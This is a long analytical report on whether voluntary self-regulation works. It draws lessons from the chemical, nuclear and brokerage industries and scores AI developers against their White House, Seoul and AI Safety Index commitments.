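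Experiments like this would be cheaper if AI models could replace human participants. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe work 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

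People and models with similar averages still played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven, while most of the models kept to a few. The best predictor of people's choices was a rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely more often when it was last than when it was leading, but it did the opposite when its instructions described a company executive who liked taking risks.

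Some of the models also probably didn't understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give the other seven models this full test. For now, a simulated race between language models shows how those models respond to particular instructions and is a poor guide to how company executives would behave.

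### Individual choices or the system around them

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who had themselves promoted nudging, criticised their field's focus on individuals. They distinguished between policies that help individuals make better choices within the existing rules, such as help with saving energy at home, and policies that change the rules, such as a carbon tax. They argued that the focus on individuals had produced disappointing results and had drawn attention and support away from changes to the system. Companies that profit from the existing rules have encouraged this focus. BP, for instance, promoted the idea that people should calculate their personal carbon footprints.

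*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) provides the best evidence that nudges can weaken support for stronger policies. In six experiments, including one with people who worked on policy, participants were less likely to support a carbon tax if they also had the option of a nudge that made green electricity the default. The nudge seems to have offered hope of solving the problem painlessly. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. In the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, the programmes also made people less keen on stricter laws.

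Thaler replied in *Nudging is being framed* (2023) that nudges were never meant to replace taxes and laws, and that a government can use both. Sunstein's reply, *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2023), compared the criticism to the arguments that opponents of reform have always used, that a reform will backfire, achieve nothing or endanger something more valuable. The two kinds of policy can also be hard to tell apart. Automatic enrolment in a pension works through individual inertia, but a law that makes every employer offer it changes the system.

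The replies are convincing as a defence of nudges that supplement other measures. They are less convincing when a company offers a milder measure as a reason not to adopt a stronger one, which AI developers have an obvious interest in doing. By Chater and Loewenstein's distinction, a pledge is a measure aimed at individuals, even if the individual is a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because it leaves the reward for speed unchanged. People were found to stop worrying about the stronger measure when they heard of the weaker one, unless somebody told them how weak it was, which is a good reason to publish honest estimates of what pledges achieve.

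Small average effects mean little when there are only a few companies. An effect of 1.4 percentage points would change the behaviour of 14,000 people among a million taxpayers, but probably of none among five AI developers. Large developers also employ lawyers and policy staff, so a reminder will seldom tell them anything new. The best reason to expect large companies to respond to a message at all is the Dominican trial, in which they responded to the threat of prison.

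The results of the audit and sanction trials should carry over better to AI developers, because they depended on incentives that large companies also have. An auditor who needs the client's money is under the same pressure whether the client makes dyes or language models. But AI developers help draft the rules, lobby against them and can threaten to move, whereas the plants in Gujarat could not rewrite the audit rules and Ostrom's participants could not leave and invest elsewhere. Developers also have much more at stake than 100 points, and the experiments provide little evidence of how people behave when the prize is that large.

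Even with five companies, some random trials are possible. A regulator could randomly choose which of a developer's safety tests to repeat, as the engineers did with the pollution readings, though it could not sensibly apply a new rule to only two of the five developers. A few dozen repeated tests would show how accurate that developer's reports are. A developer could also introduce a new review in some of its teams before the others and compare what the teams find.

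## What self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries

Several industries promised to regulate themselves after a disaster, with far more money at stake than in any experiment. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and observed that they appeared in industries that people thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. The chemical and nuclear industries both had this reputation in the 1980s. They responded with very different programmes, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

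### The chemical industry's pledge to pollute less

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

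The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how much and which kind, so using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to revoke the membership of companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by the end of the 1990s it had not expelled any for this.

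Members might still have improved because their peers embarrassed them or taught them better methods. But the programme could also attract polluters who wanted protection from scrutiny, and who would then have less reason to clean up. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats these problems as adverse selection and moral hazard, and adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it.

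King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for these effects in the toxic chemical releases of 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. American law requires plants to report these releases every year. The number of participating companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

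Adding up pounds of different chemicals would have been misleading, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill the government treats as an emergency. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each year and each narrow branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected releases, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

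Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that stayed out, and they released more than expected for their size and branch. Their scores also improved more slowly, by 0.045 less per year than those of non-members, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The results are good evidence that members improved no faster than other companies, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

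After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care sped up their yearly reductions in weighted emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped most by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. Yet the association could truthfully have reported great progress since the programme began, because the whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A list of the safety measures that AI developers have introduced since signing a pledge could be just as misleading.

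### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) followed 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted the accidents that killed someone or hospitalised at least three people. Members had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but members were also the larger companies in the more polluting branches of the industry.

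To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a law that was already forcing some companies to cut certain air pollutants. The pledge cost those companies little extra, so they had a reason to join that was not obviously connected with accidents. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year.

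That figure is hard to take at face value. It implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members did. It was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Measured against the members' actual record, that would still be a worthwhile fall of about 30%.

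*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explains why the same companies might keep a promise to prevent accidents but neglect a promise to cut pollution. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention, and the company then saves on insurance and lawsuits. Cutting pollution takes new equipment, and companies gained little from it because the law did not limit many of the chemicals. By the same logic, AI developers would be most willing to keep promises to protect their models from theft, which is also good for business, and least willing to keep promises to delay a release.

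The association eventually accepted that its gentle approach was not enough. By 2002 it was replacing the old codes with a new management system and introducing some outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are so rare that this study could have missed a modest improvement, but the emissions study did not have that problem.

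Better audits did reduce pollution in the Gujarat experiment, but the auditors there measured chimney emissions and reported them to a regulator that could close the plant. Responsible Care's certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, and the company chose and paid them. An auditor who checks whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework is doing something more like the certifiers' work. Repeating the developer's tests on the model itself is more like measuring emissions.

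The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. The summary gives no figures for non-members, so it cannot be used to test whether members improved faster than non-members, as King and Lenox did.

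### What the chemical companies gained

Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined how chemical companies' share prices moved in the five days after an accident at another company. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the cost was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible.

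Competitors lost less when the company that had the accident belonged to the programme, and those outside the programme benefited as much as those inside. Barnett and King thought that greater openness might explain the smaller losses. They cite a city manager who lost many of his fears after touring a local Exxon plant and seeing its precautions and monitoring.

Investors may have been right to worry less, if the programme prevented accidents or made harsh new laws less likely. But members were cutting emissions no faster than other companies, so the industry regained some trust without doing what the pollution code promised. Regaining trust also removed part of the original reason for the programme, because once an accident at one company no longer hurts the others, they have less reason to press a careless member to improve.

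### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 damaged every American nuclear operator. Utilities cancelled about 100 planned plants, according to Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), and industry leaders set up INPO in less than six months. The Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to a presidential commission, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that the utilities incorporated INPO before the commission published its final report. Either way, the utilities knew that the government was about to act.

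INPO's founding chairman said that each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident anywhere would affect them all. The Price-Anderson Act also links them financially, by making the operators of all the other reactors contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of government regulation of nuclear power, argues that the Act made the operators one another's insurers and that this is why they created INPO.

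The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes INPO's own description of how it works. Members fund INPO's budget of about $110 million through dues based on their number of sites and reactors. About a third of the technical staff are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected another 650 industry specialists to help with short assignments in 2025.

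INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review, traditionally by 18 to 25 people, and a smaller visit. The inspectors watch crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that are often stricter than the law. They give the plant an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5 and present the results to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, INPO analyses data from every plant for early signs of decline. When it issues recommendations after a serious event at one plant, every other plant has to act on the most important ones.

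INPO keeps the scores from the public but has used them to embarrass executives in front of their peers. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives the latest rating of every company by name. A chief executive whose plant did badly had to face colleagues who understood the rating and could suffer from the next accident.

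If a plant fails to improve, INPO goes first to the chief executive, then to the board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. In its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO said that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that doing so would limit the utility's ability to obtain insurance. The industry's collective insurer sees INPO's evaluation reports, so a utility can't hide a poor one from it.

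The NRC can close a plant. INPO tells operators to report legal violations to the NRC and reports them itself if they do not. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO passed its own assessment to the NRC, and after one of them the NRC ordered a shutdown. Arbel cites INPO as an example of an industry adopting safety norms before regulators wrote them into law. That may be true of particular norms, but the NRC was already licensing and inspecting every plant when INPO began.

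### What INPO can take credit for

According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical American nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

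INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because much of its work is aimed at these outcomes. But every American nuclear operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they could in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Later, some states opened electricity generation to competition, and a few companies bought many of the plants. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) associated these two changes with a 10% increase in plants' operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. Even an INPO executive, Jeff Place, gave utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

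The NRC's role is also uncertain. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If that is right, either INPO achieved a good deal without a strict regulator, or the threat of a shutdown was enough even though the NRC was slow on other matters.

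Utilities also have commercial reasons to want more electricity and fewer shutdowns, and neither is a good measure of the chance of a disaster. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid by 2002, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the hole was growing. INPO introduced special reviews of such corrosion the following year. The United States has not had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that a few decades without one can't show how much safer the plants have become.

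After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry then placed its new Center for Offshore Safety inside its main lobbying organisation. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks lobbying would damage its credibility.

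### Stockbrokers and the power to expel

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that regulates American brokerage firms. Most of its money comes from fees the firms pay, based on their revenue, staff and trading. Industry representatives sit on its board, but people from outside the industry hold more seats.

Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business. FINRA uses this power regularly. In 2016, it expelled 24 firms and barred 517 individuals. Its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that also inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA is therefore closer to co-regulation than to the voluntary codes of the chemical industry.

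Critics say that FINRA is still too lenient with its members. Using its public records, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found work in the industry again within a year, even though FINRA had made their records public. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

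FINRA also missed Allen Stanford's fraud, which took in about $7 billion before the SEC sued him in 2009. A committee of FINRA's own board reported that year that at least five sources had warned FINRA staff between 2003 and 2005 that Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. The staff did not investigate properly, partly because they doubted that they had authority over the certificates. The SEC had also failed for years to act on warnings, so self-regulation was not solely to blame.

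Other critics think that FINRA has too much power for a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. If a private American AI body could shut a developer out of the market, a court might similarly require a government agency to review the decision first.

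No comparable brokerages operate outside FINRA, so it is hard to tell whether investors are better off than they would be if the SEC regulated brokerages by itself. Plenty of misconduct persists despite FINRA's compulsory membership and frequent expulsions.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that made this commitment went on to improve.

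Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators frequently inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor record of obeying the law or had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. Such a threat seems to have made the commitment less sincere, or drawn commitments from companies that had never meant to keep them. This complicates the theory that companies regulate themselves to avoid a law, because the threat that leads them to make a pledge may also make the pledge insincere.

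Publicity can influence companies that have made no promises. In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator began to issue press releases about employers that had committed serious violations, in most regions only when the penalty was at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, compared what happened around workplaces whose penalties were just above the cutoff with what happened around those just below it. The violations in the two groups were about equally serious, so any later difference was probably due to the press release.

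Johnson found that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. He estimated that the regulator would have needed another 210 inspections to improve compliance as much. Employers seemed mainly to fear how their own workers would react, for instance by demanding higher pay or leaving.

AI developers could be vulnerable to the same pressure, because they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily change jobs. But the press releases described violations that a government inspector had found and penalised. A newspaper story about a broken AI pledge usually has no official finding behind it, and the developer can dispute what the pledge meant.

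The same regulator also runs a scheme that honours workplaces with good safety practices. Arbel supports similar prizes for AI companies and notes that participants' injury rates are about half their industries' averages. But the regulator admits only workplaces that already have good records, so the gap does not measure how much the honour improved their safety. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, so comparisons between its members and other companies are biased in the opposite direction.

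### How AI developers compare

Four conditions recur in these cases: companies suffer from one another's failures, someone can see how well each company performs, the group can exclude those that break the rules, and a government is ready to step in. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by Andrew King, similarly says that effective programmes can draw on outside coercion and judge compliance impartially, and adds that they need a forum for revising the rules.

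| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Stockbrokers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Visible performance | Emissions public by law | Peers and insurer see inspections | Examiners can read the firm's records | Mostly hidden inside the company |
| Power to exclude | Available but unused | Suspension threatens insurance | Expulsion ends the business | None that would stop development |
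| Government behind it | Did not enforce the codes | NRC can close a plant | SEC supervises FINRA | EU can fine; no American operating licence |

Three industries are too few to tell which conditions are essential. But Responsible Care had a strong shared fate and unusually good public data, and its members still cut emissions no faster than non-members, which suggests that these two conditions are not enough.

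Whether AI developers share a fate depends on the kind of failure. A serious accident could lead to strict laws for all of them, while a smaller one might send customers to a rival. Nuclear utilities mostly had captive customers in their own regions when they founded INPO, so they lost no sales by helping another plant. Competitors can still share a fate. Barnett and King cite an older study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. INPO also survived the arrival of competition in parts of the electricity market, although by then its members had worked together for years.

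A shared danger can even encourage recklessness, as in the crowded race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled. Nuclear operators responded to theirs with restraint because they could inspect one another and put pressure on the laggards.

AI developers would find that kind of inspection harder to accept, because a visiting engineer from a rival company could learn how to train a better model. A reactor's control room holds few secrets that would help another utility win customers. An AI body could hire independent inspectors instead, but they would lack some of the current expertise that borrowed staff bring to INPO. The body would also need something to measure. King and Lenox had a decade of compulsory reports on hundreds of chemicals, and they warned that a study like theirs would be nearly impossible in many industries. AI developers have no equivalent record of dangerous behaviour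 by their models, and no agreed way to weigh one kind of failure against another.

The largest gap in self-regulation for AI is that exclusion from an industry body would have little effect. A developer that left could keep training and selling models, because it needs neither an operating licence nor compulsory insurance. Governments could change this by buying only from members, or by requiring insurance that non-members would struggle to get. If leaving had no such consequence, the body would have roughly the powers that the chemical association had in the 1990s.

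The small number of leading AI developers is an advantage for self-regulation. INPO had only 27 members in 2007, few enough for every chief executive to know the others, while Responsible Care covered well over 100 companies. But INPO could rely from the start on a regulator that licensed every plant and had its own inspectors. American AI developers would start without such a regulator, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that the developers' promises would be less reliable until someone regularly inspected every company.

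## Scoring AI companies against their public pledges

No American regulator routinely inspects AI developers, so academics and campaign groups have checked the companies' promises themselves. They work mostly from what the companies publish and score each promise with yes-or-no questions or a letter grade. Their scorecards are the most direct evidence on whether AI companies do what they promise. Some of the scorers also hope that a bad mark will embarrass a company into doing better.

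### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House published a three-page text that did not specify what would count as keeping a promise or who would check.

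*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 indicators, each based on a phrase copied from the commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that companies controlled their own scores. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

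The average company scored 52%, as Wang and colleagues report in the published abstract. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Try to make models misbehave before release, using staff and outside experts (red-teaming) | 35% |
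| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate people about it | 35% |

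The 92% figure is inflated because companies whose models produce no sound or images got those points automatically. Anthropic got all four of its points for this commitment that way. The eight companies whose models do produce sound or images averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

Vague promises were hard to score. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, and Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a company also acted against the promise. In Meta's case, encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

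### One promise, from wording to score

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards. The signatories promised to protect their weights with measures including "a robust insider threat detection program", which would detect employees trying to steal or leak them. The program was supposed to match the protection each company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

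Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of an insider risk programme at each company. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions one among its security measures. Amazon did not, because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models. OpenAI did not earn the point either.

The commitment on weights has two other indicators. Anthropic got the point for keeping its weights in a secure environment. It did not get the point for restricting access to staff who need it, because its policy describes tools for managing access without specifying that they limit access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, on this commitment. The insider programme contributed 3.3 percentage points to its overall 80%.

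Anthropic earned that point by mentioning a programme in a document. Nobody checked whether the programme was robust or as strong as Anthropic's protection of its trade secrets, although the company had promised both. Amazon may watch its employees just as closely without saying so publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of their security, since those details could help a thief.

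According to the paper's abstract, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights. One was Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in the detailed scores. If the detailed scores are right, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%, not 17%. In either case, low scores can reflect a lack of disclosure as well as poor security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were meeting their commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without endangering their weights, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators.

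### Early signatories and work already under way

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The later start does little to explain the gap, because the second group still had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The White House asked much the same of every company, including some that mostly did not develop models and had few model weights to protect.

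The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, which gave points for membership because the forum lets companies share information about risks.

All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway, but none got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which brings in no customers. One would expect this if companies mostly kept the promises that suited them commercially, though two indicators out of 30 are weak evidence for a general rule.

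The scores do not measure how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. When Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to find more documents, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. The first companies signed half a year later, and Apple signed a year after that, so work finished before signing could count as keeping the promise. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers could apply the same indicators to documents from before July 2023, or to similar companies that never signed.

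Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and some give themselves more credit than Wang and colleagues did. Meta says it shared information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave points for sharing only if a company passed on unpublished information. Salesforce cites its payments to people who find security flaws, but does not specify that they cover flaws in its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists each commitment beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies because it at least gives outsiders a definite claim to check.

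A year after the first seven companies signed, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Her findings largely agree with the scores, although both rely on what companies chose to disclose.

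### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. These commitments are easier to check than the White House commitments because they required a specific document by a specific date.

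Three of the 16, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published frameworks before they made the promise, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with one. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how all 20 signatories responded:

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
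| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original 16 are among the twelve. The total had not grown by December 2025. When the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined nine leading companies in June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, almost 16 months after the deadline.

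Publishing a document was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' AI safety promises, concluded just after the deadline that most of the 16 had not kept every part of it. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, even though Meta and xAI are among METR's twelve.

Still, the number of frameworks among the original signatories rose from three to ten. Most appeared before any law required one, so this is among the better evidence that a voluntary commitment can get companies to do something new. The deadline and the public's ability to see which companies missed it probably helped. Comparing signatories with non-signatories adds little. The two non-signatories in the 2026 index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have no frameworks, but both are Chinese and work under different rules. Z.ai, which is also Chinese, signed but did not publish one.

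### What the frameworks commit companies to

AI companies' safety frameworks differ greatly in how much they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

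Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Matching the best practices there would earn 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and most didn't mention a senior executive responsible for risk.

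Vague wording makes many of the promises hard to break. Most companies say only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or that they will take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company has not specified what it considers too dangerous, outsiders can't show that it took more risk than it had pledged to accept.

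Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in a company's framework, not whether the company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company is following its framework, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress, though Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

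### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Most of the evidence was public, though five companies also answered a survey. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

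The first edition, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Numerical scores are available for the three editions since then, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. The July 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's website and the December ones from the Future of Life Institute's full report:

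| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |
| *Average of all graded* | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
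| *Average of the seven graded every time* | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average for all graded companies fell below its starting point, but only because Alibaba Cloud and Mistral joined with low scores. The seven companies present throughout improved in the first half-year, then lost most of the gain. The top three kept nearly all of theirs. The average for the other four rose from 0.82 to 1.10, then fell to 0.83. These averages combine a rise at Meta with a steep fall at xAI.

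Small changes in these figures mean little. Between the last two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military work. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03, which is too little to show that its safety work got worse.

The grades also reflect the scorers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Losing marks on that indicator may do little to shame a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

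Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its weights, so its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also considers it a risk in itself to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe. This is a reasonable reply to a low score on tests of built-in safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral lacks the framework it promised at Seoul. Meta published a framework while it was also releasing model weights.

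### Rankings as a nudge

A ranking is a nudge, though it may also harm a company if customers, job applicants or officials act on it. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" to offset the commercial incentive to put profit before safety.

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He cited the response to the survey as evidence that companies care. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that three of the seven graded companies answered in July 2025. Five of eight answered that December, and five of nine in 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta started to reply during this period, while xAI stopped.

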